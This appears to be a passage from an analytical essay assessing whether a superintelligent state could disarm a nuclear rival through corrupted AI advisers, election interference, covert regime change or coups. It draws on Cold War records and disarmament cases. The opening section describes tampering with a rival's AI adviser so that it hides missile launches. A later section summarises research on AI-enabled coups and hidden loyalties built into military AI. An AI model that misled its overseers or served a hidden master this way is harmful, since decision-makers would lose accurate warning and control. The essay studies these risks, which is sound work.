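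An attacker who spent years making an enemy's AI more reassuring could be worse off if the enemy discovered the tampering than if the tampering had failed. Officers who found that their own system had been concealing missile launches would probably conclude that a first strike was close, since there are few other reasons to conceal them. They would also have reason to reject the next reassuring message, even if it was true, and their government might end up believing only the alarming reports.

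The advice itself might reverse under pressure. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 looked safely passive until a deadline meant that staying passive would lead to defeat. If an attacker strengthened this kind of caution in a rival's AI adviser and checked the result in peacetime, the check would be weak evidence of how the adviser would behave with minutes to decide. The attacker's own AI might be no better at predicting the change. In several of Payne's games, a model identified the signs of a coming nuclear strike, forecast restraint anyway and lost.

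The game from the section on deterrence theory shows how little risk of this kind an attacker can afford. An unpunished attack was worth 10 points there, and retaliation cost the attacker 100. Suppose corrupted advice cut the chance of retaliation to 5 percent, which would be a remarkable success. The attack would then be worth 10 − 110 × 0.05, or 4.5 points. Now let *b* be the probability that the tampering itself provokes a nuclear launch before the attack begins. The whole plan is worth

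4.5(1 − *b*) − 100*b* = 4.5 − 104.5*b*,

which is negative once *b* exceeds about 4.3 percent. An attacker with more to lose could accept even less.

The same tampering would be less dangerous in a slow dispute over trade or a border, where the attacker wants a concession. If the corrupted adviser recommended something strange, officials would most likely hold another meeting to discuss it.

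## What the record of foreign interference shows about democracies and autocracies

Governments have tried for decades to choose or remove one another's leaders, so political capture has a longer record than any attempt to corrupt a leader's AI. Those governments used money, propaganda and local allies, without superintelligent help. The results show which obstacles an AI would have to overcome and how those obstacles differ between democracies and autocracies.

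### Interference in elections

*Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) provides the most thorough count of attempts to sway foreign elections. It includes cases where a state deliberately acts, openly or in secret, to help or hurt one side in another country's election, and where the act carries significant costs or risks. Campaign money, threats to cut aid and planted scandals count, but praise for a candidate does not.

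Between 1946 and 2000 the United States intervened in this way 81 times and the Soviet Union or Russia 36 times. The two powers intervened in about one in nine of the period's 937 competitive national elections. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extended the data to 2014 and added 37 percent more cases. Nearly two-thirds of the original 117 interventions were kept secret from voters before election day. The methods varied widely. In the Philippines in 1953 the Americans drugged a candidate just before a press conference, and in 1956 the Soviet Union gave up a military base in Finland to help the side it preferred.

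On average, help from one of the two powers raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points. Levin calculates that a shift of that size from winner to loser would have changed the result of seven of the 14 American presidential elections since 1960.

Secrecy seems to reduce the benefit. In further analysis of the same cases, open interventions added about 5 points and covert ones about 2, and the covert estimate was often too uncertain to rule out no effect. An open promise or threat works because voters know which power is making it. An attacker trying to capture a nuclear rival would have to act in secret and lose that advantage.

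These estimates have limits. Great powers choose which elections to enter, and they may prefer the ones they expect to influence. The data also omit undiscovered interventions. Winning an election is only the first step in political capture, because a party can take a foreign government's money and then ignore what that government wants.

### Covert regime change

In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six open American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. The side Washington supported came to power in 39 percent of the covert cases and four of the six open ones.

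Covert operations fail more often partly because they have to stay small. Every new participant may talk, or may already be working for the other side. Herbert Weisshart, a CIA officer who worked on several of these operations, estimated a 50 percent chance that security forces had penetrated an anti-Soviet resistance cell of ten people. If each member carried the same independent risk, the risk per member would be about 7 percent, and a group of 40 would have about a 94 percent chance of being penetrated.

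The results also depended heavily on the method. Some operations used more than one method, so the attempts in this table add up to more than 64.

| Method | Attempts | Share in which the US-backed side took power |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering in an election | 16 | 75% |
| Sponsoring a coup | 13 | 69% |
| Promoting a democratic revolution | 8 | 50% |
| Supporting dissidents | 35 | 11% |
| Assassination | 3 | 0% |

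The high figures for elections probably overstate what the CIA achieved. In France, Italy and Japan, the parties it supported were already ahead in the polls. Where American help looks decisive, it was expensive. In Chile in 1964, the United States paid more than half the cost of Eduardo Frei's presidential campaign, or about $8 per voter. Adjusted for inflation, the same spending per voter in an American presidential election would now cost more than $10 billion. A state made rich by AI could afford that but would have trouble hiding the spending.

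Covert attempts succeeded about 70 percent of the time against American allies, 43 percent against non-aligned states and 10 percent against the Soviet bloc. Eight of the 64 attempts took place in states that had nuclear weapons or acquired them during the operation. Six were in the Soviet Union, where O'Rourke counts five of the republics separately, and two were in China, where she counts Tibet separately. All eight failed, but they are weak evidence about the effect of nuclear weapons. They all relied on dissidents, the method with the worst record apart from assassination, and the police states they targeted were good at finding dissidents. But the nuclear danger did limit what Washington was willing to try, because American planners feared that openly supporting a revolt could start a global war.

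Even successful operations rarely produced an obedient government. According to *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of O'Rourke's book, governments that came to power with American help were no less likely than other states to have a military dispute with the United States in the following ten years, and no more likely to vote with it at the United Nations. O'Rourke attributes this to new leaders inheriting the pressures that had made their predecessors difficult. Leaders who followed Washington's wishes anyway looked like puppets, and about half of all the leaders it installed later lost power violently.

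This is a serious problem for political capture. A Russian president who owed his job to Washington would still face pressure from generals, and probably from most voters, to keep the country's nuclear weapons. To keep control of the state, the attacker would have to change that pressure or protect the president from it for as long as the weapons existed.

Failed attempts were worse than doing nothing, as governments that survived one were far more likely to have a military dispute with the United States afterwards. Part of that difference must reflect existing hostility, since the United States targeted governments it was already quarrelling with. Leaders often went ahead even when success was unlikely. The CIA director's notes from a 1970 meeting with Richard Nixon about Chile give the chance of success as perhaps one in ten. Chile could do little in return, but a nuclear power that survived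 a plot could do the plotter much more harm.

### Interference in nuclear-armed states

Levin's article does not sort targets by whether they had nuclear weapons. Israel was among the countries where the United States intervened most often, and France and India were among the Soviet Union's most frequent targets. All three built nuclear weapons partway through the period, so the totals do not show how many interventions came afterwards.

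Russia's 1996 election is one clear case. The United States paid to fly in campaign experts to help Boris Yeltsin, who beat his Communist challenger. Russia kept its arsenal, and whatever Washington gained lasted less than four years, until Yeltsin handed power to Vladimir Putin at the end of 1999.

The Soviet Union made several attempts on American presidential elections. CSIS's *Russian Meddling in the United States*, a brief by a Washington research institute based on declassified files, describes four of them:

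- In 1964 Czechoslovak intelligence spread material portraying Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, as a racist. He lost in a landslide, but a former officer thought the campaign had worked better in developing countries than in America.
- In 1968 Moscow secretly offered Hubert Humphrey, the Democratic candidate, help that included money. He refused it and lost to Nixon.
- In 1976 the KGB sent newspapers a forged FBI memorandum claiming that Henry Jackson, an anti-Soviet senator seeking the Democratic nomination, was gay. Jackson lost to Jimmy Carter.
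- In February 1983 the KGB told its officers in the United States to begin working to defeat Ronald Reagan, and to find contacts on the staff of every other candidate. Reagan won 49 of the 50 states.

Moscow got the result it wanted in the American presidential races of 1964 and 1976, but nothing suggests that it caused either. By the 1980s the CIA estimated that Moscow was spending over $3 billion a year on propaganda and covert influence worldwide. Its failure to prevent Reagan's re-election in 1984 is the most relevant case for nuclear weapons, because the KGB feared him more than any other American leader of the period and had almost two years to prepare.

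Russia resumed these efforts against Western democracies around 2015. Way and Casey (2018) list interventions in elections in the United States, France and Britain, which all have nuclear weapons. None of the three has since given up its weapons or come under Moscow's control.

The best measurement of an effect on voters comes from the 2016 American election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans to their answers in repeated surveys. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organisation that ran accounts posing as ordinary Americans. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four of its posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

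The distribution of the posts also made them unlikely to change votes. One percent of the respondents received 70 percent of the posts, and strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinions, polarisation or voting. Their central estimate was that the posts lowered Donald Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

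The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the posts had no effect, and it covers only Twitter. Russian intelligence also stole and published Democratic Party emails, which newspapers and television reported on for weeks, and those leaks may have mattered more than the posts. A superintelligent state would not necessarily repeat the Agency's mistake of reaching mainly people who already agreed with its message.

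### The campaign against the neutron bomb

Soviet leaders seem to have had more influence on one American weapon than on any American election. In June 1977 The Washington Post revealed plans to build neutron warheads for use in Europe. A neutron bomb releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast than an ordinary nuclear weapon, so it could kill tank crews while doing less damage to nearby towns. Soviet propagandists presented it as the perfect capitalist weapon because it killed people and spared property.

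Moscow encouraged protests against the neutron bomb through Western communist parties and the World Peace Council, an international organisation it funded. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Western governments. In the Netherlands, more than a million people signed a petition that communists had helped to start. In April 1978 President Carter postponed production of the weapon.

János Berecz, a senior official in Hungary's ruling party, later called the campaign one of the most successful since the Second World War. Yet Carter had doubts about the weapon himself. He also wanted European governments to agree in advance to host it, and they were reluctant. The protests made it harder for them to agree, but many of the protesters were churchgoers and social democrats who would have disliked a new nuclear weapon without any encouragement from Moscow. Nobody has found a convincing way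 to separate the Soviet contribution from the protesters' own.

Even if Moscow was mostly responsible for the delay, it affected only one kind of warhead in an American arsenal of roughly 25,000. The United States did not need that warhead to retaliate, and Reagan ordered its production in 1981. The Soviet Union then campaigned against new medium-range American missiles in Europe. The Heritage Foundation (1984), a conservative institute in Washington, pointed out that Moscow neither unseated the West German and British governments in 1983 nor stopped the missiles from arriving.

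The neutron bomb was an unusually easy target because it was new, frightening and not yet in service, and the decision needed the consent of several nervous allies. An attacker trying to persuade a democracy to give up its submarines would have none of these advantages. It might do better to oppose improvements to the arsenal one at a time and wait for the existing weapons to age, which would take decades.

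### Influence operations with AI

Early operations that used generative AI increased their output more than their influence. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert campaigns that used its models, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a company in Israel. The campaigns had used AI to write comments, translate articles and invent online identities, but this did not seem to have noticeably increased their audience.

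In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues found clearer evidence of what AI adds by studying a website with Russian ties before and after it began to use a language model. The model helped the site's operators publish more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. If readers were already ignoring most propaganda of this kind, as Eady's results suggest, the extra volume might change very little.

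Romania's 2024 presidential election is the most dramatic case of suspected interference in this period. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist sympathetic to Russia, had been polling in single digits but won the first round on 24 November with about 23 percent. Shortly before the run-off, the government released intelligence reports describing coordinated TikTok accounts and undeclared payments to influencers. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December.

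It is unclear how much foreign interference contributed to Georgescu's success. The intelligence reports compared the methods with Russia's but did not publicly prove that Moscow had run the campaign. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the TikTok promotions that ended up helping him. Many voters were also angry with the established parties and may have needed little persuasion. The released evidence was mostly about paid promotion and coordinated accounts, so the case does not show that AI can win an election.

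The Romanian case shows how quickly an unknown candidate like Georgescu can come close to power. It also shows that a democracy can react before he takes office, although the reaction did damage too. Some Romanians believed foreigners had nearly stolen the election, and others believed the judges had. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won the rerun in May 2025, after the authorities had barred Georgescu from standing. Romania has no nuclear weapons, and the public evidence contains no comparable near miss in a nuclear-armed country.

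Foreign interference may become more targeted. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that was developing AI for personalised propaganda. According to the documents, the company had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures. The researchers did not find that GoLaxy had used the profiles in an operation in the United States, and the company denied the account. Profiles of politicians would still be much more useful for political capture than posts aimed at random voters.

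In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warn that large groups of AI agents could remember past conversations, coordinate with one another and pose as whole communities, making a fringe opinion look widespread. This is a forecast, and the experiment in which eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 point is a reason to doubt that such agents would easily sway opinion. But people who resist an argument may still change their behaviour if they think everyone around them has accepted it.

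### Different weaknesses

Henry Farrell and Bruce Schneier explain in *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018) why the same propaganda can harm one kind of government and help another. They distinguish what citizens need to agree on from what they can safely disagree about. In a democracy, people argue about policy and who should govern, but they need a shared belief that elections are fair and that the loser will accept the result. An autocrat also needs everyone to know who is in charge, but he is safer if his critics do not know how many others share their views, because people who learn that they are a majority may act together.

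Confusion therefore has opposite effects in autocracies and democracies. Flooding the internet with contradictory stories can help an autocrat, since his opponents no longer know whom to trust. In a democracy, it can weaken the belief that votes decide who governs. This gives a foreign attacker a fairly cheap way to damage a democracy, but damaging it is not the same as controlling its government. A divided country may fail to agree on a budget and still have submarines on patrol and a president who can order them to fire.

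Autocracies have a different problem with information. Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that autocrats lack the elections, free press and open criticism from which democratic leaders learn that a policy is failing. Subordinates hide bad news because reporting it is dangerous. An autocrat may hope to learn from AI what his officials won't tell him, but a system trained on their false reports, or on data from citizens who know the state is watching, will repeat the same errors and make them seem more authoritative.

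Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows how much damage this can do. American officials said Putin's advisers were misinforming him about how badly the war was going because they were afraid to tell him the truth. Before the invasion, Russian intelligence had also spent years recruiting Ukrainian officials to help take over the country. Some did help, especially in the south, but the government in Kyiv survived. Few attempts at political capture have started with better access to a country's language, businesses and politics than Russia had in Ukraine.

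An attacker could exploit an autocrat's poor information by telling him what he already wants to believe, since he would have fewer independent people around him to contradict it. But the attacker would also find it harder to know whether its messages had reached him intact, because the officials passing them on would have their own reasons to change them.

Outsiders can gain influence in more places in a democracy, including parties, newspapers, lobbying firms and campaign funds, but the same openness makes influence hard to keep. Suppose foreign help raised a friendly party's chance of winning each election from 50 to 70 percent, far more than most past interventions could have achieved. The party would have a 99.8 percent chance of winning at least one of the next five elections (1 − 0.3⁵), but about a 17 percent chance of winning all five (0.7⁵). Courts, legislatures, local governments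 and the armed forces could also resist it while it was in office.

An attacker who needed control for only a few months might accept those odds. With one friendly American president in office, it could seize a neighbour or attack a US ally and expect no nuclear response. Attacking American cities would be much riskier, since the cabinet could try to remove a president who refused to retaliate, and he might not stay friendly anyway.

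Foreign powers have fewer ways to interfere in an autocracy. Its security services watch for foreign money, and rulers who fear a coup fill important posts with loyalists and set rival agencies to watch each other. In O'Rourke's data, nearly all American-backed coups against democracies succeeded, but only three of six against autocracies did. All six autocracies were military regimes or built around one man, and none was a well-organised single-party state like China. The comparison is not quite fair, because the democracies were mostly weak countries friendly to Washington, where American agents could move about freely. Guatemala and the Dominican Republic are therefore poor evidence that France would be easy to overthrow.

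The nine nuclear states also do not divide neatly into democracies and autocracies. The United States, Britain, France, India and Israel hold competitive elections, while China, North Korea and Russia do not offer voters a real choice of leader. Pakistan holds elections, but its generals have the main say over its nuclear weapons. Influencing Pakistani voters would therefore do little to help an attacker who had no influence in the army.

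### Taking over with fewer people

AI might change these patterns by reducing the number of people a plotter needs. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, develops this idea in a 2025 report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the podcast AXRP. He distinguishes a military coup, in which officers seize power suddenly, from an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela.

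A military coup does not need majority support. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to. Few of them want to fight their own comrades, so most join the side they think will win. Plotters therefore seize broadcasters and public buildings to make victory look certain. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest are unsure what everyone else thinks. Soldiers' expectations about who will win are the same kind of shared belief that Farrell and Schneier describe, and they can break down quickly in an autocracy. In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow, and few Russian units tried to stop it before he called it off the same day.

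Someone plotting a coup still needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers may refuse an illegal order, and officials may stop work. After one military coup in Ghana, widespread discontent eventually led the officers to hand power back. Davidson thinks sufficiently capable AI could replace many of these people. A leader with exclusive access to it could outmanoeuvre his opponents, run the government without its civil servants and use robots in place of soldiers who would disobey. Davidson notes that current American law might allow the military to build robots that simply follow the president's instructions.

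Using fewer people would also make a plot easier to hide. On Weisshart's estimate, a group of 40 had about a 94 percent chance of penetration, while a group of five would have about a 29 percent chance. The machines' records or unusual behaviour could also expose the plot, so the real improvement might be smaller.

Davidson adds that a plotter could win during a constitutional crisis even if only 10 percent of an automated force obeyed him, as long as the other 90 percent did nothing. Machines that did nothing would be even more useful to a foreign power that had captured a nuclear state, because they would not retaliate. But human crews still carry out launch orders, and a government that feared a coup could keep it that way.

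Davidson's main examples involve domestic plotters. A foreign government would face extra difficulties because it lacks the legal claim to command the armed forces that a president staging an executive coup already has. It would have to build a hidden loyalty into the rival's military AI or work through someone inside the country.

A local partner would solve the problem of legitimacy, but once he controlled the state and its nuclear weapons, he would need his foreign patron much less. O'Rourke found that the only installed leaders willing to keep serving American interests were those who depended heavily on American aid. AI could make such leaders more dependent. If a new ruler's police, army and administration all ran on the patron's models, the patron could threaten to switch them off or turn them against him. This is probably the most important way AI could make political capture last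 longer than it did in the Cold War, because automated forces could also suppress the opposition that used to bring down foreign puppets.

The foreign connection would be dangerous if it came out during the takeover. In Singh's account, soldiers hold back because they do not want to kill their countrymen, and many might fight if they learned that the new government worked for an enemy. Officers in charge of nuclear weapons could conclude that their country was under attack. Soviet commanders reportedly agreed to ignore launch orders even from the home-grown plotters of August 1991, and a government that seemed to take orders from abroad could expect less obedience.

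### Which regime is more exposed to each route

Persuasion aimed at the public is more likely to work in a democracy, because voters are easy to reach and politicians have to listen to them. The neutron bomb campaign shows that public pressure can affect a decision about nuclear weapons, at least when leaders already have doubts. Outsiders who want to persuade the leader personally can reach an American president through many more people than they could Xi Jinping, but more people can also tell the president that he is wrong. An autocrat is harder to reach, but once he believes something false he may go on believing it for years, and he is likely to be in office much longer.

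Subversion depends more on a country's armed forces than on its political system, so we can learn little about it from election interference. Democratic officers travel, use foreign apps and post about their lives, which makes it easier for recruiters to learn about them and approach them. Autocratic security services watch their officers more closely, but fear and corruption give those officers reasons to hide failures from their superiors. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that, according to American intelligence assessments, corruption in China's missile force had left some missiles filled with water instead of fuel. If that is true, people in a closely watched nuclear force hid a serious weakness from their leaders, and a subverter might be able to hide one too.

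The difference between influence and control is largest for political capture. The record suggests that a superintelligent state would find it easier to gain some influence in Washington, London or Paris than in Beijing or Pyongyang. But it would then have to keep that influence through several elections, or help a local ally end real elections without provoking the rest of the state. It would struggle to gain any foothold in an autocracy, but one in the right place could last for decades.

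The best opportunity in an autocracy would probably come when the ruler died or fell seriously ill, especially in China, where it is not publicly known who would then control the nuclear forces. Rival successors would need money, information and allies quickly, and one of them might accept help without looking closely at its source. An attacker who had spent years cultivating the eventual winner could gain more from a single succession than from interfering in a dozen American elections. If it had cultivated the loser, the new ruler would have nuclear weapons and a good reason to find out who had helped his rival.

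## What the cases of nuclear weapons given up show

An attacker who captured a nuclear rival's government would be safest if that government then scrapped its weapons, because no later government could use them against the attacker. Four states have given up nuclear weapons, all as the Cold War ended. South Africa dismantled six bombs of its own, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus handed over weapons that the Soviet Union had left on their territory. No foreign rival had captured any of these governments, so the cases mainly show what else can lead a state to disarm and how much outsiders contribute.

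### South Africa

South Africa built its nuclear bombs under apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white minority rule. F. W. de Klerk, president from 1989 to 1994, revealed them to parliament in March 1993. In that address, *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (De Klerk 1993), he said South Africa had decided in 1974 to build them because it feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa. According to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, the country had six bombs by 1989, each containing 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and planned to drop them from British-made Buccaneer bombers.

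South Africa's plan for its nuclear weapons had little to do with retaliation. *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (van Wyk and Möser, 2019) describes a plan in which the government would at first keep the weapons secret. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would quietly tell the United States and other countries about them, and if that had no effect, it would announce them publicly and perhaps test one. The government hoped Washington would then step in to defuse the crisis. Giving up six bombs meant to attract an ally's attention is a much smaller step than giving up a force that deters a nuclear rival.

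Very few people had to agree for South Africa to give up its nuclear weapons. The head of government controlled the programme directly, and only some ministers knew it existed. The state arms company stored the bombs in separate parts, and staff needed four approvals to join them, including a code that the president kept. De Klerk took office in September 1989 and soon called together a few ministers and officials. Waldo Stumpf, a nuclear official who attended, recalled no debate about whether to dismantle the bombs, only about how. De Klerk ended the programme that November. By September 1991 the uranium was back in storage and South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars all members except the five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons.

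Other governments had been pressing South Africa to join the treaty since 1975, mostly without success. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly finds that strong states get what they demand only about a third of the time. His chapter on South Africa, *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, recounts how Soviet satellites found a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977 and Moscow alerted Washington. Under threats from several governments, South Africa called off a test and promised not to develop nuclear explosives, but it continued its program in greater secrecy and built its six bombs.

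Harsher sanctions in the 1980s did not stop the programme either. Pauly argues that South African leaders believed the threats but doubted that joining the treaty would end the punishment, since the same governments were also punishing South Africa for apartheid. He calls this the assurance dilemma, in which a target that expects to be punished whether or not it complies has little reason to comply. A superintelligent state would have an extreme version of this problem, because a rival that disarmed in return for a promise to be left alone would have given up its best means of enforcing that promise.

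South Africa decided to give up its nuclear weapons after the danger had receded. In December 1988 it signed an agreement under which 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola, and the Cold War was ending. The government's own Department of Foreign Affairs had also argued against the bombs. In a September 1988 memorandum, it pointed out that they had not stopped attacks by the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement fighting apartheid, and had left the country more isolated. It asked whom anyone could use such a weapon against in the "sparsely populated openness of Africa". The government did not accept the argument for another 14 months. In that time President P. W. Botha, who had built up the arsenal, left office after a stroke, and the country completed another warhead.

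Historians disagree about whether De Klerk also wanted to keep the bombs from the ANC, which was likely to win a free election. Pauly considers fear of an ANC government with nuclear weapons one of the clearest reasons for giving them up. According to MacKinnon's (2025) review, *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*, Möser found no evidence for this motive in the archives or his interviews. Yet van Wyk and Möser had earlier described a November 1989 memorandum showing that the state nuclear corporation wanted South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly in case the ANC took power. Niel Barnard, the intelligence chief at the time, later called the fear an important reason, while Stumpf denied that it had influenced De Klerk. Some officials clearly had this motive, but it is less clear that De Klerk shared it.

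Foreign campaigners may also have contributed to South Africa's disarmament. *Role of moral foundations in the nuclear disarmament of South Africa* (Das, 2022) argues that movements abroad tied the bomb to apartheid, which made both harder to defend. This somewhat resembles the propaganda campaign that Bostrom imagined, though Das regards such moral claims as neither necessary nor sufficient for disarmament. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001), which drew on dozens of interviews with South African policymakers, found partial support for explanations based on security, bureaucratic politics and international pressure, but could not single one out.

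Outside pressure probably mattered most by making apartheid expensive. In December 1989 De Klerk told his cabinet that the government could hold out for another ten or fifteen years, but that it should negotiate before it had to yield. Reaching that point had taken 14 years of pressure, even though South Africa was isolated, had only six bombs and had no nuclear-armed enemy on its borders.

### Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

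The Soviet Union left some 30,000 nuclear warheads when it broke up in December 1991. Ukraine had more than 4,500 of them, the world's third-largest arsenal. About 1,900 of those were strategic, meaning they were for long-range missiles and bombers. Kazakhstan had about 1,400 strategic warheads and Belarus about 80.

Ukraine could not launch the missiles on its soil (positive control), but it had some ability to block a launch (negative control). Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025), in *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*, debate the details with the historian Mariana Budjeryn, whose book they review. Only the Russian president had the briefcase and codes for ordering a launch. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked for a button that could block one, but his specialists found this infeasible. Instead, he shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr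 Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine and was not supposed to obey Moscow without it. Ukraine's ability to block a launch therefore depended on Mikhtyuk's loyalty. Ukrainian personnel also guarded the stored warheads.

Of these cases, the handover of the short-range weapons comes closest to subversion. Ukraine had agreed to send them to Russia by May 1992, but in February Kravchuk halted the shipments. According to Polina Sinovets, the Ukrainian defence ministry was then heavily under Russian influence and resumed them without the civilian leaders' consent. If she is right, a rival's influence inside a ministry helped remove nuclear weapons against a president's wishes. But Ukrainian and Russian officers had belonged to the same armed forces until a few months earlier, an advantage that no foreign power would have in Washington or Beijing.

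The strategic warheads took longer. Ukraine's parliament had committed the country to non-nuclear status in 1990, partly because of the Chornobyl reactor disaster four years before and partly because the commitment offered a way out of the Soviet Union. After independence, Ukraine asked for something in return. In a statement signed with Russia and the United States in January 1994, it obtained reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium in the warheads, American money for dismantling missiles and bombers, and promises about its security. Russia, Britain and the United States signed those promises that December in the Budapest Memorandum. The last warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996.

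Pressure and payment worked better in Ukraine than in South Africa, largely because keeping the weapons was a poor alternative. Ukraine could not enrich uranium, so it would have struggled to maintain the warheads or replace them as they aged. Its economy was shrinking, and it needed loans and recognition from Western governments that insisted on disarmament. Washington and Moscow, rivals for over 40 years, also both wanted Ukraine to give up the weapons. Steven Pifer, who took part in the negotiations as an American diplomat, thinks they might have ended differently if Kyiv had seriously believed that Russia would one day invade.

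Kazakhstan briefly claimed the status of a temporary nuclear state because Soviet tests had taken place on its territory from 1949, according to *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*, The Strategy Bridge's review of Budjeryn's book. It sent its last warheads to Russia in April 1995, and Belarus did the same in November 1996. Budjeryn found that each country's willingness to disarm depended heavily on its relations with Russia. Ukraine felt the least secure of the three and bargained hardest. An attacker whose growing power frightened its rival would therefore make that rival less willing to disarm.

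### The Soviet collapse

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats the Soviet collapse as evidence that a state can outgrow and outlast a nuclear rival without defeating it. Within three years, the Soviet Union lost almost everything its arsenal might have seemed to protect. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989 while Soviet troops there stayed in their barracks. Germany reunited in October 1990 as a member of NATO. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, and by the end of that year the Soviet Union had split into 15 countries. No Soviet leader is known to have threatened to use nuclear weapons to prevent any of this.

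Such a threat would have been of little use, because nobody was invading and missiles are no help against demonstrators or citizens voting for independence. Mikhail Gorbachev was reluctant to use even much milder force. Soviet troops killed civilians in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius, but he never ordered the sustained repression that might have held the country together. The arsenal may even have made it easier to let Eastern Europe go, because a country with tens of thousands of warheads does not need a buffer of allied states to keep invaders out.

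West German money helped to buy the nuclear-armed Soviet Union's consent to the loss of East Germany, its most important ally. West Germany agreed to give Moscow 12 billion marks and lend it another 3 billion without interest, largely to cover the cost of withdrawing Soviet troops. Competition with the United States had also strained the Soviet economy, though historians dispute how much this mattered compared with low oil prices, failed reforms and nationalism in the republics.

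But Washington did not plan the Soviet break-up and for a time argued against it. On 1 August 1991 President George H. W. Bush told Ukraine's parliament that Americans would not aid those who promoted "suicidal nationalism". The same parliament declared independence on 24 August, days after coup plotters cut Gorbachev off from his nuclear launch terminal. Soviet politicians made the most important choices, and no foreign power had installed them.

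Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear arsenal, so invading Russia in 1992 would have been just as suicidal as invading the Soviet Union ten years earlier. The United States had outlasted the Soviet Union, but Russia could still destroy it, even though Russia was a weaker and temporarily friendlier rival.

### Arsenals that survived upheaval

Other nuclear states went through severe political turmoil and kept their weapons. China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, two years before Mao Zedong began the Cultural Revolution, a campaign that purged much of the government and led rival factions to fight in the streets. China tested its first hydrogen bomb during this turmoil, in June 1967.

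Russia in the 1990s would have been a promising target for anyone hoping to buy a nuclear arsenal. Its economy shrank by roughly 40 percent, the government often failed to pay its officers, and in October 1993 Boris Yeltsin ordered tanks to shell his own parliament. The United States spent heavily to help Russia guard its weapons and dismantle some of them, which gave American officials unusual access to Russian nuclear sites. But the government kept thousands of warheads, which were among the few things that still made Russia a great power.

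In Pakistan, General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in October 1999, 17 months after the country's first nuclear tests. The army already had the main say over the weapons, so the coup changed little about their control. Pakistan's earlier coups came before it had nuclear weapons. President Bill Clinton had tried to persuade Sharif not to test. After India tested in May 1998, Clinton phoned him repeatedly and offered aid if Pakistan refrained, but Sharif went ahead within weeks because the aid did not outweigh the threat from India and the anger of his own public.

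New rulers in these countries inherited the old rulers' enemies, and the weapons also gave them prestige and bargaining power. Anyone who captured such a government and wanted it to disarm would have to remove the reasons for having an arsenal as well as the people in charge of it.

### Britain's Labour Party

Britain came closer than any other established nuclear power to electing a government committed to disarmament. The Labour Party's 1983 manifesto promised a non-nuclear defence policy within five years, and in 1987 the party again proposed to scrap Britain's nuclear submarines. Labour lost heavily both times, with 27.6 percent of the vote against the Conservatives' 42.4 percent in 1983, and 30.8 percent against 42.2 percent in 1987. It dropped the policy in 1989.

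Defence was only one reason for these defeats. A group of Labour politicians had left to form a new party, which joined with the Liberals to take a quarter of the vote in 1983, and the Conservative government had just won the Falklands War. But in polls, most voters consistently opposed giving up the weapons unilaterally, so the promise probably reduced Labour's support. The party's members had reached their position mainly through their own long argument about nuclear weapons. The Soviet government encouraged the wider peace movement, but there is no good evidence that it caused the party's decision.

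Typical foreign help would not have won Labour the 1983 or 1987 election. In Levin's data, an intervention by a great power added about 3 percentage points to the favoured side's vote. If Labour had taken all 3 points from the Conservatives, it would still have trailed them by about 9 points in 1983 and 5 in 1987.

A Labour victory might not have led to disarmament. In 1964 the party promised to renegotiate the agreement under which Britain was buying American Polaris missiles, but it kept the missiles after winning the election. The Labour government of 1974 to 1979 secretly continued an expensive project to improve their warheads. A foreign power that had gained control of the party's manifesto would still have had to control its ministers in office when the armed forces and allies objected.

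### The base rate

The share of nuclear states that have disarmed depends on whether to include those that inherited weapons they could not launch.

| What to count | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States that built nuclear weapons and later gave them all up | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| States that built or inherited nuclear weapons and gave them all up | 4 of 13 | 31% |
| States that gave them up after a foreign rival captured their government | 0 of 13 | 0% |

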